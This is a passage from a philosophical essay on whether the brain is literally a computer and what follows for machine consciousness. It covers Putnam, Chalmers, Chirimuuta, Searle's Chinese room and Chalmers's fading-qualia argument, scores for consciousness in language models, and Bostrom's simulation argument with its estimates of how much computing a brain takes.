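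Chalmers admits that such a fake would satisfy his definition if it could exist, and he leaves open what further condition would exclude it. Neal Anderson and Piccinini proposed one in 2024. They require a physical state to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as its label does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3, which we label 0, 1, 0, 1. We can tell from the temperature T+2 that the rock has reached the third step, but we can't tell from the label 0 whether it is at the first step or the third. The temperature carries more information than the label, so by their condition the rock isn't computing.

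In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) still defends a weaker version of Putnam's result. He argues that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of an automaton, which is the sequence of states from a single run. Chalmers could accept this, since he denies only that implementing the trace is enough to implement the automaton.

Searle anticipated part of Chalmers's reply. He conceded that a tighter definition of computation, one that required causal relations between the program's states, would probably rule out the claim that walls run WordStar. But he thought that computation would still depend on an observer. Chalmers accepts this only in the sense that a system usually implements several automata and observers choose which of them to mention. Whether the system implements a given automaton is, for him, an objective matter. His answer implies that everything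 computes something, since even a rock implements an automaton with a single state that never changes. On his account, then, "the brain computes" is literally true but almost uninformative until somebody specifies which computations the brain performs.

### Chirimuuta's analogical reading

Even if implementation is objective, neuroscientists' models may not describe computations in the brain. In *Interpreting Neurocomputational Models*, which summarises a chapter of her book *The Brain Abstracted*, Chirimuuta argues that researchers have to simplify the brain because it is so complicated. One way is to treat it as something they understand better, such as a computer. This lets them concentrate on inputs, outputs and the mathematics in between, and ignore the rest.

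Marr, for example, described certain cells in the retina with a mathematical function that helps to pick out edges, and said that the cells compute it. Chirimuuta calls this the literal interpretation. On her analogical interpretation, the function captures a pattern that interests researchers, but that doesn't mean the cells compute it. She adds that the nervous system, unlike a computer, doesn't divide cleanly into input, computation and output.

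In *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*, Chirimuuta holds that the similarities between a neural system and a computer depend partly on scientists' aims and techniques. Scientists decide, for instance, that some features of the brain are for processing information and that others only keep the cells alive. This goes further than Hesse, for whom an analogy depends on properties that the two things really share. One attraction of Chirimuuta's view is that neuroscientists need not choose between theories like Chalmers's and Piccinini's before doing their work.

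The usual reason for interpreting the brain as literally a computer is that computational models predict its data well. When a mature model does so, many neuroscientists and philosophers take that as grounds for saying that the brain performs the modeled computation, since the model's success would otherwise look like luck. Coelho Mollo's *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism* takes a moderate position of this kind, mainly about representations. But predictive success alone doesn't show that the brain computes, just as an accurate weather forecast doesn't show that a storm computes.

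Some computational models not only predict a behaviour but also describe the processes that produce it. Richmond agrees in *How Computation Explains* that the success of such models needs explaining, and that calling them metaphors doesn't explain it. In Richmond's view, computer science gave researchers a good language for describing how the parts of a brain act on one another, and good questions to ask about them. Methods can be useful in a new field without showing that its subject is the same kind of thing as the original one. Engineers have modelled traffic jams with the mathematics of fluids, and hospitals have used the methods of Formula 1 pit crews to move patients out of surgery.

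Richmond's explanation is good, but it may give more support than it appears to for the view that the brain is literally a computer. If a model succeeds because it correctly describes the parts of the brain and how they affect one another, then on Chalmers's account the brain implements that model. The reason we don't call traffic a fluid is that it is made of different things, whereas what a computer is made of hardly matters.

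Sprevak, in *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, accepts that computational models of the brain simplify but denies that this makes them analogies. Calculators and computers literally compute if anything does, yet our descriptions of them are also simplified. We say that a pocket calculator adds, although addition covers all numbers and the calculator handles only those with few enough digits. Programmers likewise describe a computer as running the program they wrote, although another program, the compiler, has reordered its steps, replaced some of its calculations with tables of answers and arranged for some steps to run in parallel.

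Chirimuuta agrees that simplification by itself proves nothing. Her case depends on a difference between calculators and brains. People built the calculator so that its physical workings would match the arithmetic, and she sees no reason to think that evolution worked like a computer engineer. Sprevak suggests that it didn't need to, because staying alive presents an animal with fairly well-defined problems, and natural selection could tune a brain to solve them without anyone designing it. Mohan Matthen, another philosopher in the discussion, also thinks evolution has produced a computer without working like an engineer.

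The desert ant gives this reply some support, because an ant that adds up its movements badly doesn't get home. If some state of its brain stands for the distance still to go, and ants have that state because it helped their ancestors find their nests, then the state would have this job whether or not a scientist ever studied it. This also suggests an answer to Searle's question about the user, since the ant itself depends on the result. Not everything that neuroscientists model will pass this test. The responses of cells in the retina may fit a convenient mathematical function even though nothing in the animal depends on that function rather than a slightly different one. Chirimuuta's caution seems right in such cases.

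Chirimuuta also limits her argument to digital computers, which keep hardware and software apart, whereas in living things structure and function depend heavily on each other. She allows that analogue computers, where hardware and software are less separate, may be a much closer analogy. Maley doubts that analogue computing has separate levels of algorithm and hardware at all. He and Chirimuuta agree on much about the brain, and differ mainly over whether to call it an analogue computer or say it is like one.

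### What a literal reading would change

If the brain meets Piccinini's definition or Maley's, the computation claim is true, and we could establish it by studying brains, without relying on their resemblance to laptops. The brain would then belong to the same class as laptops, crank calculators, slide rules and possibly thermostats.

Knowing that something belongs to a class tells us only what all members of the class have in common. If we learn that whales are mammals, we can infer that they suckle their young, but not that they have legs. If we learn that the brain is a computer, we can infer that something in it carries values and that a mechanism processes them by rules. We can't infer that it keeps instructions in a memory, since a crank calculator is a computer and has no instructions. We also can't infer which algorithm it uses, since the same machine can run different ones, such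 as repeated addition and halving.

If the brain were literally a computer, it would be natural to ask, as Marcus does, what kind of computer it is. But a literal reading would not answer that question, and it makes one bad argument more tempting. The argument is that a laptop finds each item in its memory by an address, and the brain is a computer too, so the brain must find its memories by addresses. This is like inferring that whales have legs because dogs do and both are mammals. Gallistel and King also argue that the brain uses addresses, but their case does not depend on calling the brain a computer.

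## From computers to minds and consciousness

Even if the brain is literally a computer, having a mind may consist in something other than computing. The brain also burns sugar, and nobody thinks that burning sugar is enough for thought. The sufficiency claim, that running the right program is enough for a mind, therefore needs a further argument. There are several, and the best of them rely little on the likeness between brains and computers.

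### Mental states as machine states

In papers of 1960 and 1967, Hilary Putnam set out machine functionalism, the view that a mental state is a state in a machine's table of states. Ned Block illustrates the idea with a machine that sells a Coke for ten cents and takes only five-cent and ten-cent coins. Putnam later tried to refute machine functionalism by arguing that a rock implements every automaton.

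| Present state | Given five cents | Given ten cents |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | Gives nothing and goes to state 2 | Gives a Coke and stays in state 1 |
| State 2 | Gives a Coke and goes to state 1 | Gives a Coke and five cents change and goes to state 1 |

Anything that behaves as the second row describes, and got there as the first row describes, is in state 2, whether it has gears or chips inside. Putnam suggested that pain is likewise the state that injury tends to cause, that tends to cause wincing and a wish for relief, and that has certain links to our other mental states. His tables gave only probabilities for what happens next, since people don't always react to an injury in the same way.

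In *Minds and Machines* (1960), Putnam compared the relation between mind and brain to the relation between a machine's logical states, which appear in its table, and its structural states, such as which of its switches are closed. The question of how the machine's two kinds of state are related sounds much like the question about minds and brains, yet nobody is tempted to think that the machine has a nonphysical part. This analogy is better than a list of shared features, such as pulses and memories, because it compares two relations. It shows that one system can have two very different true descriptions, but not that "in pain" and "in such-and-such a brain state" are descriptions of that kind.

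For that, Putnam relied on multiple realisability, the idea that the same mental state can occur in physically different systems. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Animals with very different nervous systems, such as people and octopuses, can have the same mental state, such as pain or hunger.
2. If that mental state were one particular physical and chemical state of the brain, every animal in pain would have to be in that physical state.
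3. The brains of people and octopuses are so different that they very probably share no such state.
4. So pain is not a physical and chemical state of the brain.
5. People and octopuses in pain do share a pattern of causes and effects, so the best explanation is that pain is that pattern.

To reach computers, we have to add that a computer could have the pattern too.

None of these steps involves a resemblance between brains and computers. The argument gets stronger as the two brains become less alike, which is why Putnam chose the octopus. Its ancestors split from ours more than 500 million years ago, and most of its neurons are in its arms.

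The philosopher David Lewis rejected the second step. Pain might be one physical state in people and another in octopuses, just as the winning lottery number can change from week to week. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that the third step depends on inconsistent descriptions. We describe pain coarsely enough that octopuses can have it, but brain states so finely that octopuses can't share ours. Under a coarser description, human and octopus nervous systems are alike in having spiking neurons, chemical synapses and nerve endings that respond to damage.

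The step to computers seems to me the weakest in the chain if we have only the octopus to go on.

All the brains in the octopus example consist of neurons, so it suggests at most that different arrangements of neurons can produce pain. Searle points out that a carburettor can be made of brass or steel but not of pigeons, so a thing that can be made of several materials can't necessarily be made of any material. Functionalists reply that if the pattern of causes and effects is what matters, it is hard to see why the material should make any further difference. The octopus example doesn't settle whether they are right. They have a better argument, in which they imagine replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial equivalents.

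### The mind as software

Block's 1995 essay *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* begins with a slogan that many cognitive scientists accept, that the mind is to the brain as a program is to the machine that runs it. This analogy explains how a mind could depend entirely on a brain and still be studied without looking at neurons. Block points out that this picture is also very unbiological, because it describes the mind at a level where living tissue makes no difference.

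Comparing the brain to a computer suggests that the brain runs separate software, which functionalism doesn't require. We can copy a program from one laptop to another because engineers keep programs separate from the hardware. What a brain has learned seems to lie largely in its connections, so we can't copy it into another brain the same way. A functionalist can accept this, because even a crank calculator, which has no software, has a pattern of causes and effects that another machine could share.

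Block also supplied two of the best-known objections to simple versions of the view. In one, he imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table that its programmers wrote in advance. Its answers would be as good as a person's, yet it would be no more intelligent than a jukebox. Nobody could build it, because an alphabet of 30 symbols gives about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ strings of 100 symbols, and the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the example shows that intelligence depends on how a system reaches its answers, not just on what they are.

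His other example meets that condition. A billion people with radios act as neurons for an hour and together control an artificial body. If they follow the rules correctly, the system has the same table of states as somebody in pain. Block doubted that there would be any pain apart from what the billion people felt individually. Many readers share this doubt, but it is only an intuition, and someone who had never encountered a brain might also doubt that 86 billion cells could produce pain.

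### Other people's minds

Most of us never consult a theory to decide whether other people have experiences. In 1865 John Stuart Mill gave a classic account of how we could justify believing that they do, using an argument from analogy. Mill reasoned that in my own case I know a chain of three links: something happens to my body, I have a feeling, and I behave in a certain way. In other people I can observe the first and last links, but not the feeling. Since their bodies and behaviour are like mine, I infer that they have feelings too.

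This is a much better argument than a list of likenesses, because in the source the body and behaviour are connected to the feeling. The usual objection is that the source is a single case, and opening one box out of eight billion would tell us little about what is in the rest. But other people have the same ancestors as I do and grow from nearly the same genes by the same process, so it would be strange if I were the only one whose brain produced feelings. In Norton's terms, our common origin is the fact that covers both cases.

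| Link | Another person | A dog | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Nearly the same as mine | Similar nerve cells and many of the same brain regions | Chips |
| Cause | A hammer hits a thumb | A door closes on a paw | Somebody types an insult |
| Behaviour | Cries out and pulls the hand away | Yelps and licks the paw | Writes that the insult hurt |

A chatbot is much like us only in its behaviour, which is poor evidence that it feels anything. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, and people write that insults hurt. We would therefore expect a chatbot to say that insults hurt whether or not it felt anything, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. People also learn the words for pain from others, but babies cry before they know any words, so people don't learn all their pain behaviour this way.

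Mill's argument for other minds starts from the bodily condition that produces feelings in my own case. Pulses and stored instructions don't extend it to computers, because I have no evidence that my feelings depend on features that a laptop shares. The argument therefore gives us almost no grounds for believing that computers have minds, though it gives us the best grounds for believing that other people do. This isn't evidence that computers lack minds, since a mind might arise in a body very unlike ours.

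### The Chinese room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is the best-known attack on the sufficiency claim. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the ones it prescribes in reply and passes them back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. He is doing what a processor does, with the rule book as his program. He argues that if running the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, it can't make a computer understand it either.

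He later stated the argument in steps:

1. A program consists of rules for handling symbols by their shape.
2. Minds have contents, which means that thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols by their shape is not enough to give them contents.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The Chinese room is meant to persuade us of the third step. The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics replied that the person who carries out a program need not share the abilities the program produces. A clerk could multiply by following the halving and doubling program as a list of orders about numbered boxes, without knowing that it was for multiplying.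 Searle's failure to understand Chinese therefore doesn't settle whether the system understands it. But the clerk example doesn't show that anything in the room understands Chinese, since multiplying doesn't require understanding.

Paul and Patricia Churchland objected to trusting our intuitions about Searle's Chinese room. Waving a magnet in a dark room produces electromagnetic waves, and light consists of electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays dark. This is because the hand moves hundreds of trillions of times too slowly, so it would be a mistake to conclude that light must be something else. Searle would also be slow, taking more than 300,000 years to run a program of a trillion steps at ten seconds a step.

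The Churchlands also suggested that a parallel network, which is more like a brain, might succeed where a serial program fails. Searle replied by imagining a gym full of people who pass symbols to one another as neurons pass signals, though none of them knows Chinese. If his argument works, it works against every program on any kind of machine, so it makes no difference to the argument whether the brain resembles a von Neumann machine.

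### Simulated storms and simulated sums

In the same article, Searle remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. He asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

One reply is that some simulations are real instances of what they simulate. A program that imitates the crank calculator wheel by wheel gets 143 for 13 times 11, and a shopkeeper can use that answer just as well as the calculator's. Similarly, a simulated chess player can really beat you. A simulated calculation is a real one because multiplying requires only the right relation between the numbers multiplied and the result, whereas rain requires water.

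The question is whether having a mind is more like raining or more like multiplying. Rain depends on a particular material and multiplication doesn't, so choosing either comparison already assumes an answer about whether minds do. The answer may also differ between mental abilities. Playing chess looks like multiplying, but it is much less obvious that pain consists in a relation between inputs and outputs.

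According to Chalmers, some properties depend only on how a system's parts interact, so they survive if we replace the parts with others that interact in the same way. He argues that consciousness is one of these properties, unlike wetness.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

The argument supports substrate independence, the claim that minds could exist in materials other than living tissue, on which the best-known argument that we live in a simulation also depends. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls it perhaps the strongest argument for that view before trying to answer it. ("Qualia" is the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.)

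Chalmers asks us to imagine Dave, who is watching a loud, colourful basketball game, and Robot, a system with a silicon chip in place of each neuron in Dave's brain. Each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the corresponding neuron does. Chalmers then supposes that Robot feels nothing because silicon is the wrong material, and works out what would follow.

1. We could go from Dave to Robot by a long series of small changes, each replacing one neuron with a chip that does the same job.
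2. Dave is conscious and Robot is not, so somewhere along the series consciousness must either stop suddenly or fade.
3. If it stopped suddenly, swapping one neuron among tens of billions would turn a vivid experience into nothing. The laws of nature show no such jumps elsewhere, and any stopping point would be arbitrary.
4. If it faded, there would be somebody halfway along, called Joe, who saw a tepid pink where Dave sees bright red and heard a distant rumble instead of a roaring crowd. But Joe's parts interact just as Dave's do, so Joe would insist that the colours were bright and the crowd loud. He would be rational, attentive and completely wrong about his own experience.
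5. Neither is plausible, so Robot is conscious after all.

The replacement parts could be chips or tiny gears, as long as they did what neurons do, so the argument doesn't depend on the brain resembling a von Neumann machine. It applies only to systems that closely copy the brain's causal structure, so it doesn't support the idea that a computer is conscious because it gives the same answers as a person. It also doesn't show that anyone could build such a system. Some philosophers, including Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, doubt that anything except neurons could do everything that neurons do.

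Joe may be less implausible than Chalmers thinks, because people with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Block also objects to Chalmers's claim that nothing in Joe is malfunctioning, since a person whose judgements about his own experience are all wrong seems to be malfunctioning, whatever his circuits are doing.

Mogensen's account avoids both the sudden stop and the fading. Suppose that an experience is a particular pattern of brain activity extending across much of the brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this with a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, a tiny piece at a time. At some point there is no definite answer to whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, though there is definitely no bronze of anyone else.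 Likewise, there would be no definite answer to whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but he definitely wouldn't have a faded one. So nobody in the series is definitely conscious and badly wrong about what he is experiencing.

This answer has two drawbacks. It requires consciousness to have borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. Mogensen replies that life developed gradually from single cells to people, and that a sharp line between the first conscious animal and its unconscious parents would not be credible. The answer also requires experience to depend on the brain's activity as a whole. Otherwise, replacing only the neurons for vision would leave Joe definitely conscious and definitely blind, but unaware of his blindness.

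Mogensen offers another comparison for readers who think there must be a sharp line somewhere. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until there is no sentence left. In the same way, the brain activity that carries an experience might weaken while the experienced colours stayed bright, and then the experience would stop. On this account, a sudden stop need not be mysterious.

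Mogensen shows that someone who ties consciousness to living brains can answer the argument without contradiction, but this is not a reason to think that consciousness is in fact tied to them. Robot also remains awkward for this position. It would say that it was conscious, and the internal steps leading it to say so would match Dave's one for one. If Robot is wrong, then Dave's conviction that he is conscious comes from a process that would have produced it whether or not he was conscious.

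### Seth's objection to the computer metaphor

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks the computer metaphor has made conscious machines look more likely than they are. Seth (2026) argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. He opens with the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious.

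Big Think's *How AI is quietly changing what we think the human mind is* reports Seth's account of how the metaphor took hold. Turing showed what algorithms can do, and McCulloch and Pitts connected simplified neurons with Turing's machines. Together, Seth says, these ideas made "a mathematical marriage of convenience" that let people ignore the biological detail. The history of McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper supports him fairly well.

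Seth objects that the metaphor leaves out several features of brains. An algorithm fixes the order of its steps but not how long they take, whereas brains work in continuous physical time. For the invented neuron described earlier, the gap between two spikes matters as well as their order. *Only what is alive can be conscious* also quotes the remark that a brain has "no sharp separation between 'mindware' and 'wetware'". And a neuron is a living cell that has to keep itself going, so it fires partly for chemical and metabolic reasons that have no counterpart in silicon.

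These are good objections to the architecture claim and to the slogan that the mind is software, but they are weaker against the other claims. A program can treat time as one of its quantities, and the differential analyser computed in continuous time with no stored program. A functionalist can also say that if metabolism affects what a neuron does next, it belongs in the pattern of causes and effects that matters. But the more biological detail the pattern includes, the fewer materials can share it, and the less likely an ordinary computer is to have it.

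Every creature we are confident is conscious is alive, but all of them also evolved on Earth and consist largely of water. Seth's positive view singles out life from these likenesses, so it needs a connection between being alive and having experiences. He proposes that experience is rooted in the brain's work of sensing and regulating the body to keep it alive. This is a serious hypothesis that goes beyond listing likenesses, but it doesn't yet explain why a liver, which is alive and closely regulated, feels nothing.

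On the other side, *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (Fitz, 2025) bases a research programme on the assumption that consciousness is a "substrate-free functional property" of systems that can perceive their own perceiving. Fitz plans to put many small learning programs in an artificial world, let them exchange predictions, and see whether they develop a shared model of themselves. Fitz motivates this partly by comparing how cells cooperate to form a body, regions of the brain to form a self, and people to form a society. These comparisons may be worth investigating, but they don't make the hypothesis probable. Even if the programs develop such a model, a critic like Seth can still ask whether having one is enough for feeling anything.

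### Scoring computational likeness

In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) estimate numerically how far the evidence supports consciousness in different systems according to 13 views, which they call stances. The most relevant here is computational analogy, which treats a system as a candidate for consciousness if it processes information as people do across reasoning, perception, language and decision-making. Other stances include biological analogy, which treats likeness to living organisms as the evidence, and integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's causal powers exceed those of its parts.

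Each stance gives weight to some of 20 general features, and experts judge 206 more specific indicators of those features. One indicator is whether each unit connects to only a small fraction of the others, as neurons do. The researchers label each feature by how strongly it supports consciousness and how rarely unconscious systems have it, then convert the labels into probabilities. For computational analogy, their conversion rules give roughly these likelihood ratios.

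| Feature | Likelihood ratio if present | Likelihood ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|
| Computational similarity to conscious systems | 29 | 0.45 |
| Biological similarity | 1.1 | 0.36 |
| Intelligence | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| Flexibility | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| Agency | 1.1 | 0.36 |
| Complexity | 1.1 | 0.73 |

Only the first feature can raise the odds of consciousness much, because the researchers assume that very few unconscious systems would have it. Having intelligence raises the odds only slightly, and lacking it lowers them.

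The researchers start every system at a probability of one in six, or about 17%. If we knew for certain that a system had intelligence, flexibility, agency and complexity, but neither computational nor biological similarity, multiplying the ratios would lower its probability to about 5%. If we knew it had all six features, its probability would rise to about 91%. The real model is less clear-cut because the experts are unsure about many indicators.

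Shiller and colleagues applied the model to 2024 language models. Computational analogy was among the stances on which the evidence counted most strongly against consciousness. The evidence favoured consciousness on only four stances, including one based on cognitive complexity, where the median probability was 0.57, and one based on whether dealing with the system feels like dealing with a person. The median on biological analogy was 0.02. The table gives the medians for all the stances combined, with equal weights.

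| System | Probability of consciousness, starting from 0.17 |
|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 |
| Chickens | 0.47 |
| Language models of 2024 | 0.08 |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s | 0.006 |

When researchers explicitly tested language models for likeness to human information processing, the models did badly. Their conversation resembles ours, but the experts judged that the processes behind it mostly differ from ours. This test uses resemblance better than the old lists of shared features such as pulses and memory, because it compares what the systems do with information and gives most weight to a likeness that few other things share.

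This stance also has some of the old problems. The researchers say it deliberately leaves open which similarities matter and how much similarity is enough, the question of relevance that Hesse tried to answer. Their model treats features as independent, though they admit that many indicators have a common cause, and they compare counting these separately to checking a newspaper story by buying a second copy of the same paper. The high score for humans does not test the stance, because the score measures likeness to humans.

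They warn against concluding that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious, because the figure depends heavily on the starting point of one in six. They trust the comparisons more. The combined evidence about language models has a likelihood ratio of 0.43, which is mild evidence against consciousness, much weaker than the evidence against ELIZA. The language models they assessed predate the reasoning systems and agents that people use now, so the scores may not carry over.

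Thirteen experts rated how plausible they found each stance, from 0 to 10. Computational analogy had the highest average, 5.9, followed by theories that consciousness consists in a system representing its own mental states, at 5.8. But ratings for computational analogy ranged from 0 to 10, so its small lead means little.

In September 2026, a group that included both Seth and researchers at Google DeepMind published a similar exercise, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026). It sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description that each treats as decisive: behaviour, computation, the causal structure of the system itself, the living organism, or the organism in its environment. A language model may do well at the level of behaviour and badly at the level of the organism. The group's estimates of the probability that current language models are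 conscious ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how they read the evidence and how much credence they gave each level. They present that spread as a measure of how much the answer depends on the assumptions, not as a range that contains the true probability.

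## From simulated brains to a simulated world

If a program that simulates a brain can have experiences, then a program that simulates many brains and a world for them to perceive could contain many people whose lives feel like ours. We might be among them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea into an argument in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). He concludes only that at least one of three statements is true, one of which is that we almost certainly live in a simulation.

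### Bostrom's three alternatives

Bostrom calls a civilisation posthuman when it has most of the technology that we can already show to be compatible with physical laws and with limits on materials and energy. An ancestor-simulation is a simulation of the whole mental history of humankind, detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious. The three statements are:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become posthuman.
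2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

They come from a formula for the fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Here f_P is the fraction of human-level civilisations that become posthuman, f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N is the average number each interested civilisation runs. The 1 stands for each civilisation's own, unsimulated history. The number of people in a history cancels out because Bostrom assumes that simulated and original histories contain the same number of people on average.

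Suppose that 1,000 civilisations reach our level, that 100 of them become posthuman, and that 10 of those want to run ancestor-simulations (the numbers are invented). If each of the 10 runs 1,000, there are 10,000 simulated histories and 1,000 original ones, so about 91% of people live in simulations. The formula gives the same answer, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 is 10, and 10/11 is about 0.91. If each runs a million simulations, the fraction rises to 99.99%.

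If N is a million, the fraction stays below half only if fewer than one civilisation in a million both survives and takes an interest. Bostrom thinks N could be far larger. So either almost no civilisations survive, or almost none of the survivors are interested, or almost everybody is simulated. He points out that the second alternative requires nearly every posthuman civilisation to lack even one rich individual who wants to run ancestor-simulations and is free to do so.

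Bostrom applies the fraction to our own case using what he calls a bland indifference principle. If 30% of people have a certain stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects, you should be 30% confident that you have it until you take a test, however different you are from other people. Likewise, if 99% of people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and nothing in your experience shows which group you belong to, you should be 99% confident that you live in one.

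Bostrom recommends dividing our belief roughly evenly among the three alternatives, since we know so little about the future. He adds that if we ever started running ancestor-simulations, we would have strong evidence against the first two.

### What the premise requires

The formula counts simulated people as observers, so it works only if they have experiences. Bostrom therefore assumes a fairly modest form of substrate independence, that a computer would in fact have experiences if it replicated a human brain's computational processes in fine enough detail, perhaps synapse by synapse. Smaller-scale details, such as the chemicals that carry signals, would affect experience only through their influence on those processes. He does not need to assume that a machine is conscious merely because it behaves like a person.

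This premise does not require brains to be built like computers. A brain with no stored program, processor or addresses could satisfy it if a computer could calculate in detail what the brain does. So neither the many differences between brains and von Neumann machines nor likenesses such as electrical pulses affect Bostrom's argument. He needs the reproduction claim, which universality supports if the brain follows rules that a computer can calculate. He also needs a restricted version of the sufficiency claim, that a program is enough for experience if it copies a brain closely.

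Bostrom's short version for the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, *The Simulation Argument* (2003), is easier to misread. He writes that we have experiences because the brain "implements a certain computational architecture", which sounds like the architecture claim. Richard Wilson, a reader, objected in a letter to the newspaper that Bostrom had conflated the idea that minds don't depend on neurons with the idea that consciousness is software.

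Wilson is right to distinguish silicon neurons wired like real ones from a program on an ordinary computer, since a mind might survive in the first but not the second. But in his journal article, Bostrom openly makes the stronger assumption that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious. Wilson also objects that human memory is completely different from computer memory. This is a good point against anyone who thinks brains are built like computers, but a computer can simulate a kind of memory it doesn't use itself.

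### How much computing a brain would take

For simulated people to outnumber the rest of us, somebody has to be able to afford them. Bostrom therefore estimates how much computing a brain would take, and one of his figures comes from the retina. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, sets out the calculation:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. They do this about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
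2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so it would need a billion instructions a second to match the retina.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain should take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

This is an argument by analogy from the retina to the whole brain. It assumes that equal volumes of brain tissue do about the same amount of work, and the result depends on whether we scale by size or by number of neurons. Moravec puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would give 10¹², a hundredth of his figure. An earlier estimate of his, which did scale by neurons but used different numbers, came to 10¹³, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

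In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom counts synapses instead. He assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second at each synapse and 5 bits in each signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounds to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thinks the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to be distinguishable from noise. The 2003 article gives both results, 10¹⁴ from the retina and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ from synapses.

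| Estimate | Method | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's earlier figure | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by size | 10¹⁴ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Synapses × signals × bits | 10¹⁷ |

The retina figure does not fit Bostrom's premise very well. Moravec says 1,000 instructions a second per neuron is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure is for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Bostrom's premise is that replicating the brain synapse by synapse is enough for experience. A program of Moravec's kind might do everything a person does without replicating the brain in that way, so the synapse count is more relevant to Bostrom's argument.

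Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. Carlsmith finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible, thinks 10¹⁵ is probably enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. Carlsmith gives less weight to scaling up from the retina, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain, and notes that the estimates do not assume that brains and computers have similar architectures. The estimates cover the computing power needed to do the tasks a brain does, but not whether a computer doing them would feel anything.

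The Rubin processor does up to 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on four-bit numbers, which is within Carlsmith's range. That speed alone doesn't make it equivalent to a brain, since a brain simulation would also need enough memory, fast access to it and the right program.

Large errors in these estimates would not undermine Bostrom's argument. He assumes that 100 billion people have lived for an average of 50 years each, or about 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds in total. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, simulating all those brains takes 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations. (Bostrom gives a range ten times lower, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) He cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could do 10⁴² operations a second, which would let it simulate all those brains in at most 15 millionths of a second. Even if each brain needed a million times more computing than the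 highest estimate, this would take 15 seconds.

The simulated people also need surroundings, but Bostrom thinks simulating these would take little extra computing power. The program could leave out the inside of the Earth, represent distant stars very roughly, and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looked through a microscope. It would have to simulate people's computers more exactly, because computers rely on tiny parts to produce results that people can check.

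The computing estimates are rough, but the assumption that simulated brains would have experiences is weaker. If they would not, a faster computer would only produce more simulations without experiences.

### Extrapolating from video games

A different, widely known version of the argument comes from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who told a technology conference that there was only a "one-in-billions" chance that we do not live in a simulation (The Washington Times, 2016). Gizmodo's *Elon Musk* quotes his reasoning. Forty years earlier, Pong had consisted of two rectangles and a dot, and by 2016 millions of people were playing together in photorealistic 3D worlds. Musk argued that, given any rate of improvement, games would become indistinguishable from reality, even if it took 10,000 years. Billions of devices would run these games, so he put the odds that ours is the original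 world at one in billions.

Musk starts from a likeness between games and the world, while Bostrom starts from a premise about minds. Games improved between Pong and 2016 mainly in what a player sees, and the player's own brain supplies the experience of seeing it. A crowd in a game can look perfectly real without anybody in it having a brain, simulated or otherwise, so better pictures are no evidence that the characters feel anything. Wilson had already made this point in the letter about Bostrom's article, arguing that the realism of computer games means nothing without the players.

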